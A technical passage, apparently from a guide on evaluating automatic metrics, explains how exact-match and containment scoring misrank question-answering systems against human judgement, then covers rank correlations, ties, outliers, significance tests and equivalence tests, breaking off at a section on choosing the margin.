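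The guarantee disappears when the rates differ between systems. If there are no false acceptances, the observed score is just $tp$, and A scores higher than B only if

$$\frac{t_A}{t_B} > \frac{p_B}{p_A}$$

Suppose people accept 80% of A's outputs and 72% of B's, so the ratio on the right is 0.9. If a metric accepts 85% of B's acceptable outputs, it must accept more than 76.5% of A's, or B will rank first. The closer the two systems are in quality, the smaller the difference in $t$ needed to reverse their ranking. Differences in $f$ can also reverse a ranking. With Mistral's replies, a 30-point gap between the two messages shrank to one point because containment accepted far more of the wrong replies to one of them.

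A correct ranking therefore depends on the metric being equally strict with every system. Even a very strict metric can rank systems perfectly, and a fairly accurate one can get the order wrong if its few errors all fall on the same system.

### Twelve systems and 301 questions

Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, compared systems with very different values of $t$. They took 301 questions from Natural Questions and collected 1,490 distinct answers from 12 systems. Ten of the systems retrieved passages from Wikipedia and gave short answers. The other two were versions of InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model, and answered without retrieving passages. The zero-shot version was given only the question, while the few-shot version was also given 64 example questions with their gold labels.

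Two of the researchers judged whether each answer was correct. They could use a search engine, and they did not know which system had produced an answer or whether it was a gold label. They disagreed on 202 answers (13.6%), and a third annotator settled those. The team then added all the accepted answers to the gold lists and scored the systems again.

Adding gold labels can only raise an exact-match score. Exact match on the original lists was therefore a lower bound by construction, with $f$ equal to 0, and the study can't tell us whether people accept every match. It does make $t$ easy to calculate, as the exact-match score divided by the manual score. These are the results for seven of the systems:

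| System | Exact match (%) | Token F1 (%) | Manual score (%) | $t$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, zero-shot | 12.6 | 27.5 | 71.4 | 18 |
| InstructGPT, few-shot | 33.9 | 50.5 | 75.8 | 45 |
| DPR | 45.9 | 52.3 | 58.8 | 78 |
| EviGen | 51.8 | 59.5 | 67.1 | 77 |
| FiD-KD | 50.8 | 61.2 | 73.1 | 70 |
| R2-D2 | 52.8 | 61.4 | 71.4 | 74 |
| EMDR² | 53.2 | 62.6 | 73.1 | 73 |

People accepted 215 of zero-shot InstructGPT's 301 answers, but exact match marked only 38 of those 215 as correct. DPR, which copies a short span of text from a passage, had the lowest manual score of all 12 systems, yet it scored 33 points higher than zero-shot InstructGPT on exact match. Exact match would have had to mark at least 139 of the 215 answers as correct, or about 65%, to rank the two systems in the right order.

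Adding few-shot examples raised InstructGPT's exact-match score by 21.3 points but its manual score by only 4.4, so most of the apparent improvement came from wording answers more like the gold labels. The few-shot version still had the highest manual score of the 12 systems, although it led the next two by only about eight questions.

For the ten retrieval systems, $t$ varied only between 70% and 78%, and exact match ranked them reasonably well. Kamalloo and colleagues report Kendall correlations with the manual ranking of 0.23 for exact match and 0.37 for token F1 across all 12 systems. Without the two versions of InstructGPT, the correlations calculated from their published scores are about 0.66 and 0.85. Exact match put 24 pairs of systems in the wrong order, and 17 of those pairs include a version of InstructGPT. As the condition on $t$ predicts, exact match was adequate when all the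 systems answered in the same style and failed when a new kind of system was added.

Kamalloo and colleagues also classified the 493 answers that people accepted and exact match rejected. About half (50.3%) meant the same as a gold label, such as "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" for "B. R. Ambedkar" or a full sentence that contained the label. In another 20.6%, the gold list was missing correct answers. For example, one question asked for an example of a US government monopoly, and the list omitted the Postal Service. In 15.0%, the answer was more or less specific than the gold label ("July 4, 1960" and "1960"). In 14%, the question was ambiguous or the gold label was wrong. One gold label gave the largest ethnic group in Mexico as K'iche' instead of Mestizos.

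Better string matching can help with differences in wording, but it cannot supply a missing or corrected answer. Token F1 only partly solves even the wording problem. If the gold label is "1995" and the output is "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995", containment match gives full credit, but token F1 is 0.25 because the shared word is one of seven in the output after normalisation.

More flexible gold labels reduced the bias in a second experiment. Kamalloo and colleagues tested seven of the systems on 444 older TREC questions whose gold labels are regular expressions, patterns that can cover several spellings of an answer. Manual scores were on average 9.9 points higher than pattern-matching scores, compared with about 24 points higher than exact match on Natural Questions. Only the two versions of InstructGPT changed position in the ranking.

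### Right order on TriviaQA, wrong order on Natural Questions

Wang and colleagues scored the same five systems with the same rules on two benchmarks, and the rules ranked the systems correctly on only one. In this table, "string" is the exact-match score for DPR+FiD and the containment score for the others. All figures are percentages.

| System | Natural Questions: string | Manual | $t$ | TriviaQA: string | Manual | $t$ |
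|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 65.4 | 79.9 | 80 | 81.6 | 89.6 | 90 |
| GPT-4 | 61.8 | 78.8 | 78 | 82.1 | 90.2 | 91 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 57.9 | 73.0 | 76 | 76.7 | 84.5 | 91 |
| DPR+FiD | 59.2 | 68.9 | 85 | 73.5 | 81.5 | 90 |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.7 | 65.5 | 77 | 71.0 | 78.4 | 90 |

(The paper also contains a second, different set of manual scores. The precision and recall that it reports for string matching are consistent with the scores shown here and not with the second set.)

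On TriviaQA, $t$ was about 90% for every system, and containment ranked them correctly. On Natural Questions, $t$ ranged from 76% to 85%, and containment ranked DPR+FiD above ChatGPT-3.5, which human judges had put 4.1 points ahead. With DPR+FiD's $t$, ChatGPT-3.5 would have gained 6.7 points and stayed ahead. The reversal would have been larger if containment had not accepted some of ChatGPT-3.5's wrong answers. The value of $f$ was about 9% for ChatGPT-3.5 and about 1% for DPR+FiD.

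An obvious explanation is that TriviaQA's gold labels include aliases from Wikipedia, while a question in Natural Questions usually has only one or a few gold labels. More aliases should raise $t$, especially for systems that have not learned a benchmark's usual wording. As expected, $t$ was higher on TriviaQA than on Natural Questions, by about 5 points for DPR+FiD and by 10 to 15 points for the language models.

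Aliases probably explain only part of the difference. Wang and colleagues sorted 100 string-matching errors per system on Natural Questions by type. For DPR+FiD, 66 involved a synonym or an incomplete version of the gold label, such as "Leonardo" for "Leonardo da Vinci", which a longer list of aliases could fix. For GPT-4, only 22 did, while 60 were paraphrases. Yet GPT-4's rate of false rejections was 57% lower on TriviaQA than on Natural Questions, a bigger reduction than aliases could achieve by fixing 22% of its errors. The questions themselves must also matter. The answer to a quiz question is usually a single name, which a system has to write somewhere in its reply, whereas the answer to a Google search may be a reason or a description, which can be worded in many ways.

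The paper does not report the number of aliases, so the two causes are hard to separate. Rescoring the TriviaQA answers with only one gold label per question would separate them. If $t$ fell to about 80% and began to vary between systems, aliases would be the main cause.

Even with uniform rates, the ranking of two close systems is easy to reverse. On TriviaQA, human judges scored GPT-4 only 0.6 points higher than Bing Chat. Their containment scores were 0.5 points apart, so the order would have reversed if $t$ for GPT-4 had been about 0.6 percentage points lower.

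### How much string matching still rejects

The systems in these experiments are now obsolete, but exact match still rejects many correct answers. *CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 model configurations on riddles that native speakers had written in 51 languages, with answers typically one to four words long. Native speakers judged most of the answers that did not match the gold label, and a pair of model graders judged most of the rest. Exact match missed about 47% of the responses finally counted as correct. The study counted every match as correct without review, so the exact-match score was again a lower bound by construction. The matching rule ignored only capitalisation, so fuller normalisation would presumably have recovered some of the missed answers.

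The rate of false rejections varied between models. Review raised accuracy to between 64% and 166% above the exact-match score for all but one configuration, which implies values of $t$ from 61% down to 38%. The exception was the smallest model, Qwen3.5 0.8B, for which $t$ was about 32%. Weaker models generally had lower values, so exact match tended to exaggerate the gap between weak and strong models, whereas in 2023 it had hidden the strength of the best system. Review also changed some rankings, with Claude Opus 4.7 Thinking moving from fifth to third.

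Normalisation corrects only some false rejections. In an earlier version of his benchmark, Epstein found that models had written "only if clinically necessary" where the key had "clinically necessary", or used a different dash in "2-6". Nine questions accounted for 107 cases in which a model failed both with and without being shown the relevant rule. A program that standardised capitals, underscores, dashes and leading articles turned 25 of the 107 into correct answers. Most of the rest paraphrased the key. When Epstein gave the models a list of options for these questions, failures fell from 107 to 16, but some of that drop may have occurred because the options made the questions easier.

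Exact match can also reject correct technical answers. *PoTRE* (2026) lists examples, including 7/5 for 1.4 and "Aspergillosis" for the less specific "Fungal infection". *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) describes one model that left out the prefix "ISBN:" before a correct book number, and another that added "American" to "country music artist" when the source did not mention a nationality. Both lost the same credit under exact match, although only the second model invented a fact.

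Researchers can check computer code without a human reader by running it. In *Less Is More* (2026), a language model wrote database queries used to analyse programs. Of these, 26.7% matched the stored query exactly, but 43.3% returned the right result. The gap was smaller for a second method, in which the model filled in a specification and a fixed program turned it into a query. That program always writes the same query for the same specification, so correct answers vary less. Exact match would therefore favour the second method even if both methods returned the right result equally often.

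Exact match is least reliable on sentence-length answers. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* reworded 33 correct answers from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, without changing their meaning, and exact match rejected all of them. Earlier, in 2024, Li and colleagues found that exact match agreed with human judgement on only 41% to 44% of answers in BioMRC and MS MARCO, two benchmarks with long gold labels, compared with 78% to 89% in Natural Questions, which has short answers. They also found that the ranking on NarrativeQA, a benchmark of questions about stories, reversed completely when human judgement replaced exact match, with Flan-T5 XL dropping from first place to last.

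One quick way to find missing gold labels is to look for unlisted answers that many models give. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), which covers the foundations of early reading, found this way that some of its answer lists lacked valid synonyms. The same check would have flagged Epstein's outdated key, which 19 of 28 models contradicted. But models can also share a mistake, so someone still has to check each flagged label against the source. On another of Epstein's questions, about a recently changed vaccine recommendation, 25 of the 28 models gave the earlier rule and the key was right.

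## Agreement in order: rank correlation over items and over systems

Kamalloo and colleagues tested 12 systems, and exact match put 24 pairs of them in the wrong order. A rank correlation turns a count like this into a number between −1 and 1, so researchers can compare metrics tested on different numbers of systems. It is 1 when the metric and people give the same order, −1 when they give opposite orders, and about 0 when the two orders are unrelated.

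### Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients

Suppose people and a metric score five invented systems as follows, in per cent:

| System | Manual score | Metric score | Manual rank | Metric rank | Difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 58 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 76 | 61 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 72 | 52 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 68 | 55 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 30 | 20 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Spearman's coefficient, ρ (rho), uses the differences in rank. For $n$ systems without ties, where $d_i$ is the difference for system $i$,

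$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8.

Kendall's coefficient, τ (tau), uses pairs of systems. A pair is concordant if the metric and people put it in the same order, and discordant if they put it in opposite orders. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Five systems make ten pairs. The metric reverses two of them (A and B, C and D), so Kendall's τ is (8 − 2)/10, or 0.6. The share of pairs in the wrong order is (1 − τ)/2, here 20%.

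Spearman's coefficient squares the rank differences, so it penalises one large displacement more than several small ones. If the metric had put A third, behind B and C, and left D and E in place, two pairs would again be in the wrong order. Tau would still be 0.6, but ρ would fall to 0.7. A ρ from one paper therefore cannot be compared with a τ from another.

### Why Pearson's coefficient answers a different question

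Pearson's coefficient, $r$, uses the scores themselves. If $h_i$ and $m_i$ are the manual and metric scores of system $i$, and $\bar{h}$ and $\bar{m}$ are their averages,

$$r = \frac{\sum (h_i - \bar{h})(m_i - \bar{m})}{\sqrt{\sum (h_i - \bar{h})^2 \, \sum (m_i - \bar{m})^2}}$$

Pearson's $r$ is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. Spearman's coefficient is the same calculation applied to ranks. For the five systems $r$ is 0.98, much higher than ρ or τ, because the metric reproduces the one large gap and its two mistakes involve systems only four points apart. A second metric that scored the systems 90, 40, 35, 30 and 29 would put them in perfect order, giving ρ and τ of 1 but an $r$ of only 0.51.

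A constant bias does not affect any of the three coefficients. The metric's scores in the table are all 10 to 22 points too low, and adding 15 points to each would leave the coefficients unchanged.

The metrics competition at the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) used Spearman's coefficient until 2014, when it switched to Pearson's. It switched because many systems have almost equal scores, and Spearman's coefficient harshly penalises a metric for reversing their order (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020, *Tangled up in BLEU*). The choice can matter a great deal. In an example from *Testing for Significance of Increased Correlation with Human Judgment* (Graham and Baldwin, 2014), two metrics tied for first place on Spanish-to-English translation with a Spearman's ρ of 0.965, but their Pearson coefficients were 0.881 and 0.971. Most of that difference came from the system that people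 had scored lowest.

Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients directly measure agreement in order, which is what matters when choosing the better of two systems. Pearson's is more useful for checking whether a large gap in the metric means a large gap in quality.

### Ties

The average scores of whole systems rarely tie, but single outputs tie constantly when a metric gives only 0 or 1. If exact match marks 50 of 100 answers right, 2,450 of the 4,950 pairs of answers have equal scores. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, show that the treatment of these pairs can decide which metric looks best. Besides $C$ and $D$, they count the pairs that tie only in the human scores ($T_h$), only in the metric scores ($T_m$) and in both ($T_{hm}$). The formula for τ given above, called tau-a, has every pair in its denominator and so cannot reach 1 if there are ties. Tau-b adjusts the denominator:

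$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(C + D + T_h)(C + D + T_m)}}$$

Tau-b still gives a metric no credit for a correct tie. Pairwise accuracy does:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{C + T_{hm}}{C + D + T_h + T_m + T_{hm}}$$

In their example, people score six translations 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, so it puts one of the 15 pairs in the wrong order. The other scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it ranks six pairs that people scored as ties. Tau-b is almost the same for the two metrics, at 0.78 and 0.77, but their pairwise accuracies are 0.93 and 0.60.

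When both the metric and the reader give only a yes or a no, tau-b, ρ and $r$ all have the same value, which is 0.69 for the roughly 15,000 Natural Questions answers in the two-by-two table from Wang and colleagues. Pairwise accuracy needs a baseline beside it, the accuracy of a metric that scores every item the same. On the Natural Questions answers, pairwise accuracy is about 73%, but a program that marks every answer right would reach about 60%, because it makes every pair a tie and people's verdicts tie on about 60% of pairs. On the English-to-German data from WMT's 2022 competition, the best metric reached 0.605, and a metric that gave every translation the same score reached 0.534.

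Metrics with finely graded scores have the opposite problem. They almost never produce ties, so they miss the ties in human scores. Deutsch and colleagues address this with tie calibration, which treats two outputs as tied if their scores differ by less than a threshold. The method tries every score difference in the data as the threshold and keeps the one that gives the highest accuracy. That threshold doesn't always work on new data. For Chinese-to-English translation, a threshold chosen on the 2021 data worked poorly on the 2022 data, possibly because the share of human ties had risen from 23% to 41%.

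Ties can also remove data without anyone noticing. If all systems get the same score on a question, as they do under exact match when all are right or all are wrong, tau-b is undefined for that question because its denominator is zero. Researchers usually leave such questions out of the average. On the 2022 data, MaTESe, a metric that produces many ties, scored 0.281 and Metric-X scored 0.270, but MaTESe's average covered 773 source sentences and Metric-X's covered 1,133. On the 773 sentences where MaTESe's scores were not all tied, Deutsch and colleagues found that Metric-X scored higher, at 0.296.

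### High over systems, low over items

Researchers calculate item-level correlations between metric and human scores in several ways. They can pool all outputs from all systems. They can correlate the scores across systems for each question and then average over questions, which tests whether the metric identifies the best answer to a question. They can also correlate the scores across the answers of a single system, which tests whether the metric identifies that system's mistakes.

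In this invented case, three systems each answer 100 questions, and two metrics, X and Y, mark each answer right or wrong. The number in brackets is how many answers both the metric and people accept.

| System | People accept | X marks right | Y marks right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 66 (66) | 50 (36) |
| B | 70 | 67 (67) | 40 (28) |
| C | 68 | 68 (68) | 25 (17) |

Metric X makes nine errors in 300 answers, and its pooled item-level correlation with human judgements is 0.93. All nine are false rejections, six for A and three for B, and they reverse the order of the systems, giving a system-level τ of −1. Metric Y gives credit without regard to correctness. For example, it credits exactly half of A's acceptable answers and half of its unacceptable ones. Its pooled correlation is 0.01, yet it ranks the systems perfectly. A metric can behave like Y if it responds to something that good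 systems happen to have in common, such as fluent wording.

The best metric can therefore differ between whole systems and single segments. Lavie et al. (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, report that large language models did well at scoring translation systems, while baseline metrics that compare the output with a reference translation did better on segments.

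### Two studies of short answers

Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, found a similar split between the item and system levels for containment match. They put 400 TriviaQA questions to nine systems, including GPT-4 Turbo and several versions of Llama 2, all since superseded. People marked every answer against the gold labels and counted underspecified answers as wrong. The task left little room for opinion, as three annotators who marked a sample of 1,200 answers each agreed with their majority verdict 98.5% of the time on average.

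Scott's pi, which measures chance-corrected agreement on single answers, was only 64 (scaled by 100) between containment match and human judgement. Over systems, the mean rank correlation ρ was 0.99 across five random draws of six systems each, and ρ was 0.98 for all nine systems. Containment scores were 10 to 22 points too low, but they put only one pair of systems in the wrong order, Llama-2 13B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct.

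This fits the condition for a biased metric to keep the right order. Containment gave each system between 70% and 82% of the credit that people did, and the manual scores ranged from 56% to 91.5%, so the uneven strictness was small compared with the differences in quality. Exact match was far less even. It gave Llama-2 13B Chat 0.25%, against a manual score of 56.5%, and its ρ was 0.67 over the same draws and 0.78 over all nine systems. (The published table also gives the base version of Mistral 7B a higher score under exact match than under containment, which is impossible, so one of those two figures must be wrong.)

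Llama-3 70B, used as a model grader, agreed with people much more closely than containment did on single answers, but the two methods were about equally good at ranking systems. The model grader had a pi of 88 but a mean ρ of 0.93. Over all nine systems, its ρ was 0.97. It reversed one more pair of systems than containment did, and people had scored that pair only half a point apart.

A study from the following year tested string metrics on less widely known facts. Libovický, Helcl and colleagues (2025), in *CUS-QA*, had native speakers write questions about Czechia, Slovakia and Ukraine, some about a text and some about a picture. Two annotators judged each answer, and an answer counted as correct only if both accepted it. For text questions, the paper puts the system-level correlations of the string-overlap metrics above 0.85, but its table of averages supports this only for chrF, which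 counts shared runs of characters. These are the correlations with human verdicts on correctness:

| Metric | Text: systems | Text: single answers | Pictures: systems | Pictures: single answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B as grader | 0.95 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.81 |

(The system-level figures are Spearman coefficients and the answer-level ones are Pearson coefficients with a yes-or-no verdict, so the columns are only roughly comparable. BLEU's system-level figure for text was 0.73.)

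Libovický and colleagues attribute the good results on text to the many names among the answers, because names leave less room for rewording than sentences do. The high averages still hide some large mistakes. On English questions about Ukraine, people scored Llama 4 Scout ten points above Llama 3.1 8B, but chrF put Llama 3.1 8B first. The ρ for that set was still 0.8.

The text experiment had only five systems for each combination of country and language. Without ties, ρ can then change only in steps of 0.1, and reversing two neighbours in an otherwise perfect ranking lowers it by 0.1. An average of 0.87 over six combinations therefore corresponds to an average of between one and two such reversals per combination.

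### Few systems, wide intervals

Five systems can be ranked in 120 ways, and eight of these give a ρ of at least 0.8, so a metric that ranked the systems at random would do that well about 7% of the time.

The usual confidence interval for a correlation comes from the Fisher transformation. For Spearman's coefficient, the 95% interval is

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{arctanh}(\rho) \pm 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{1 + \rho^2/2}{n - 3}}\right)$$

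With a ρ of 0.8, this interval runs from −0.46 to 0.99 for five systems, from 0.50 to 0.93 for 20, and from 0.70 to 0.87 for 100. For the nine systems in the TriviaQA study, it runs from 0.89 to 1.00 for containment match and from 0.14 to 0.96 for exact match. The evidence that containment match ranks systems well is therefore fairly strong, but exact match could rank other systems of the same kind anywhere from very poorly to very well.

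The formula is only approximate with so few systems, and it assumes normally distributed scores. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, recommend the bootstrap instead. This method randomly resamples both the systems and the input documents with replacement, keeping the original number of each, and recalculates the correlation. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the correlations form the interval.

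Both the systems and the documents need resampling. Deutsch and colleagues built 95% intervals on half of their data and checked them against the other half. The intervals contained the system-level correlation 82% to 98% of the time when they resampled both systems and documents, but 58% to 70% of the time when they resampled only the documents. A researcher who resamples the 400 questions but keeps the same nine systems will therefore get an interval that is too narrow for judging how the metric would rank new systems.

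Even with 16 summarisation systems and 100 news articles, the interval for the τ of ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of consecutive words, ran from −0.09 to 0.84, so ROUGE-2 might put anywhere from about a tenth to more than half of system pairs in the wrong order. On an older collection with 58 systems, the interval was 0.49 to 0.74. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) also found wide intervals for summarisation metrics, which narrowed with larger samples.

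### Weak systems make a metric look better

System E in the first example is so much worse than the rest that almost any metric would put it last, so the four pairs that include it, out of ten, are easy to order. Without E, ρ falls from 0.8 to 0.6, τ from 0.6 to 0.33 and $r$ from 0.98 to 0.60, although the metric has not changed.

The same thing happened in a much larger comparison of search systems. A language model judged the relevance of search results for the 2024 TREC conference, and the resulting ranking of 75 systems had a τ of 0.89 with the ranking from human assessors. When Clarke and Dietz (2024) left out the bottom 15 systems in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, τ fell to 0.84. This removed 1,005 of the 2,775 pairs, and the two values of τ imply that only about 1% of those had been in the wrong order. Among the top 20 systems, where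 researchers look for progress, τ was 0.51, which means about a quarter of the pairs were in the wrong order.

Pearson's coefficient is even more sensitive. At WMT's 2019 competition, two of the 22 English-to-German systems were far worse than the others. When Mathur and colleagues removed them, $r$ fell from 0.97 to 0.81 for BLEU. For YiSi-2, a metric that compares a translation with the source text instead of a reference, it fell from 0.92 to −0.01, so nearly all of its apparent agreement with human judgement came from those two systems.

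Mathur and colleagues identify outlier systems with a rule based on medians, which a few extreme scores barely affect. They take each manual score's distance from the median manual score and divide it by 1.483 times the median of all those distances. A system whose result exceeds 2.5 is an outlier. In the first example, the median score is 72 and the median distance is 4, which gives 7.1 for E and at most 1.3 for the others. The rule uses only manual scores because a system whose metric score is badly wrong is evidence against the metric and should stay in. Even so, removing outliers can hide a metric's failure. On Gujarati-to-English translation, removing the one outlier raised $r$ for BLEU from 0.83 to 0.97, because BLEU had scored that system too high. Reporting the correlation both with and without outliers is safer.

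A low correlation among the best systems may mean that they are too close for the data to separate, so it does not prove that the metric fails on good output. Mathur and colleagues calculated $r$ for groups of four neighbouring German-to-English systems, and BLEU's $r$ was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth but −1 for the top four. Clarke and Dietz acknowledge that noise may also explain some of their differences, since people had judged only 27 queries.

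Kendall's coefficient counts a reversal of two nearly equal systems as heavily as a reversal of two very different ones. An alternative is to group the pairs by the size of the difference in metric score, as Mathur and colleagues did with 1,362 pairs of translation systems. Where BLEU scores differed by less than 3 points but the difference was statistically significant, people found no significant difference in quality for more than half of the pairs. For significant differences of 3 to 5 points, this was still true of about a quarter. Researchers can use such figures to judge how large an improvement has to be before it is worth believing, which they cannot do with a single coefficient. IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track*, a competition for metrics of translated speech, evaluates metrics at the system level with "soft" pairwise accuracy, which gives a metric more credit the closer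 its statistical confidence in each comparison is to that of the human scores.

### Testing whether one metric beats another

Suppose metric 1 correlates with manual scores at 0.95 over 12 systems and metric 2 at 0.85. Testing each correlation against zero does not show whether the two differ from each other, and neither does checking whether their confidence intervals overlap. Both correlations use the same outputs and manual scores, so chance variation in the choice of outputs tends to affect them together.

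Graham and Baldwin introduced Williams's test to metric evaluation for this reason. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the two metrics' Pearson correlations with people, $r_{12}$ their correlation with each other, and $n$ the number of systems. The test statistic is

$$t = \frac{(r_1 - r_2)\sqrt{(n-1)(1 + r_{12})}}{\sqrt{2K\frac{n-1}{n-3} + \frac{(r_1 + r_2)^2}{4}(1 - r_{12})^3}}$$

with $K = 1 - r_{12}^2 - r_1^2 - r_2^2 + 2r_{12}r_1r_2$. The researcher compares it with a t distribution with $n - 3$ degrees of freedom. For the two metrics above, $t$ has to exceed 1.83 for significance at the 5% level in a one-sided test. If the metrics correlate with each other at 0.90, $t$ is 2.13 and the difference is significant. If they correlate at 0.82, $t$ is 1.69 and it is not. The more alike two metrics are, the easier it is to show that one is better.

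When Graham and Baldwin applied the test to WMT's 2012 competition, only 34% of the comparisons with BLEU showed a significant improvement, and no metric beat BLEU significantly on every language pair. Many published improvements in correlation may therefore have been due to chance.

Williams's test assumes normally distributed scores and rarely detects a difference when the correlations are moderate. It detected 81 significant differences among 231 pairs of metrics for German-to-English translation, where the correlations averaged 0.9, but only three when Deutsch and colleagues shifted the correlations down to an average of 0.6.

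They recommend a permutation test instead. A program puts the two metrics' scores on a common scale. It then swaps the two scores for each output with a probability of one half and recalculates the difference between the correlations. After many repetitions, the p-value is the share of random differences larger than the real one. The method works with Kendall's or Spearman's coefficient as well as Pearson's, and at either level.

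Deutsch and colleagues checked the permutation test by weakening ROUGE-1, a metric based on shared single words, so that it scored only a random part of each summary. The permutation test detected the drop in quality more often than a bootstrap test did, and Williams's test almost never detected it. String metrics for short answers often have moderate item-level correlations, as chrF and ROUGE-L did in CUS-QA, so the permutation test is the better default for them.

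## Agreement in value: distribution tests and error measures

A metric can rank documents in the same order as human judges and still give every document the wrong score. These errors matter to a researcher who wants to report that a system gets 70% of its answers right, though not to one who is only choosing between two systems. To check for them, researchers compare each document's metric score with its human score, often starting with a significance test.

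### The Wilcoxon signed-rank test on six documents

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test checks whether paired differences are centred on zero. In this invented case, people and a metric have scored the same six documents:

| Document | Manual score | Metric score | Difference | Rank by size | Signed rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 6 | −6 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.33 | −0.12 | 4 | −4 |
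| 3 | 0.50 | 0.42 | −0.08 | 3 | −3 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.36 | +0.06 | 2 | +2 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.22 | −0.03 | 1 | −1 |
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.54 | −0.16 | 5 | −5 |

The researcher subtracts each manual score from the metric score, ranks the differences by absolute size, and then gives each rank the sign of its difference. The positive ranks add up to 2 and the negative ranks to 19.

If the metric's errors were symmetric around zero, all 64 patterns of six signs would be equally likely. The positive ranks add up to 2 or less in three of those patterns (no positive ranks, only rank 1, or only rank 2), and three more patterns are equally extreme in the other direction. The p-value is 6/64, or 0.094, which is not significant at the usual 5% level, although the metric scored five of the six documents too low. With six documents, the lowest possible p-value is 2/64, or 0.031, which requires all six differences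 to have the same sign.

Exact match on single answers produces many differences of zero, which the usual version of the Wilcoxon signed-rank test discards. The remaining differences are all +1 or −1, so they tie in rank and the test only compares the number of false acceptances with the number of false rejections. Suppose a metric makes ten false rejections and no false acceptances in 1,000 answers. The p-value is 2/1,024, or about 0.002, but the bias is only one percentage point. A significant result is therefore evidence that the metric is biased in one direction, but it doesn't show that the bias is large.

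The test also does not detect errors that cancel out. A metric that scores half of the documents 0.3 too high and the other half 0.3 too low would pass.

### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two whole distributions and ignores which scores belong to the same document. For any value $x$, let $F_h(x)$ be the share of manual scores at or below $x$ and $F_m(x)$ the share of metric scores at or below $x$. The test statistic is the largest gap between them:

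$$D = \max_x |F_h(x) - F_m(x)|$$

For the six documents, the gap is largest at 0.42. Five of the six metric scores are at or below that value but only two of the manual scores are, so $D$ is 3/6, or 0.5. Even this large gap has a p-value of 0.47, because two random samples of six often differ by that much. (The usual p-value assumes independent samples, and scores for the same documents are not independent.)

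The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can detect differences in spread that the Wilcoxon test misses. If people give every document 0.5 while a metric gives half of them 0 and half 1, the differences are centred on zero, so the Wilcoxon test would not detect a disagreement. But $D$ is 0.5, so the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would detect one with enough documents.

### Why a high p-value is not agreement

Both tests found no significant difference on the six documents, but this does not show that the metric agrees with people. As Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, a p-value is calculated on the assumption that there is no difference, so it can only be evidence against that assumption. A high p-value may mean that the difference is small, or that the sample was too small to reveal it.

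Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. For *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology* (2025), Murphy, Merz and colleagues read the discussion sections of 599 articles from ten psychology journals. They estimate that 76% to 85% of articles discussing a non-significant finding made this mistake. Only 4% to 8% explicitly said that the effect might exist and the study had failed to find it.

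The mistake also gives researchers who hope to validate a metric a reason to score fewer documents by hand, because a smaller sample makes a non-significant result more likely.

### Equivalence tests

A standard difference test starts by assuming no difference, whereas an equivalence test starts by assuming that the true average difference is at least as large as a margin $\delta$. The researcher chooses $\delta$ as the largest average difference that would not matter. Data count as evidence of agreement only if they contradict the equivalence test's starting assumption.

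Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends a procedure called two one-sided tests. With $n$ documents, a mean difference $\bar d$ and a standard deviation of the differences $s$, the researcher calculates

$$t_L = \frac{\bar d + \delta}{s/\sqrt{n}}, \qquad t_U = \frac{\bar d - \delta}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

A sufficiently high $t_L$ rules out a bias of $-\delta$ or lower, and a sufficiently low $t_U$ rules out a bias of $+\delta$ or higher. The metric passes at the 5% level if both results are significant. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the mean difference lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$. (The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test uses 5%.)

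For the six documents, the mean difference is −0.088, with a 90% interval from −0.17 to −0.01. The metric fails at a margin of 0.05 because the data are still compatible with a bias three times that large. The sample shows neither that the metric is biased nor that it is close enough.

Now suppose a metric scores 200 documents with a mean difference of −0.02 and about the same standard deviation, 0.094. The difference from zero is significant (p = 0.003), but the 90% interval, from −0.031 to −0.009, is well within the margin. If we had relied on an ordinary significance test, we would have rejected the metric for a real bias that is too small to matter.

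The margin also determines how many documents people need to score. By Lakens's approximation, a metric with no true bias and a standard deviation of 0.094 needs about 31 documents for an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 0.05, and about 190 with a margin of 0.02. A metric with a small true bias needs more.

### Choosing the margin

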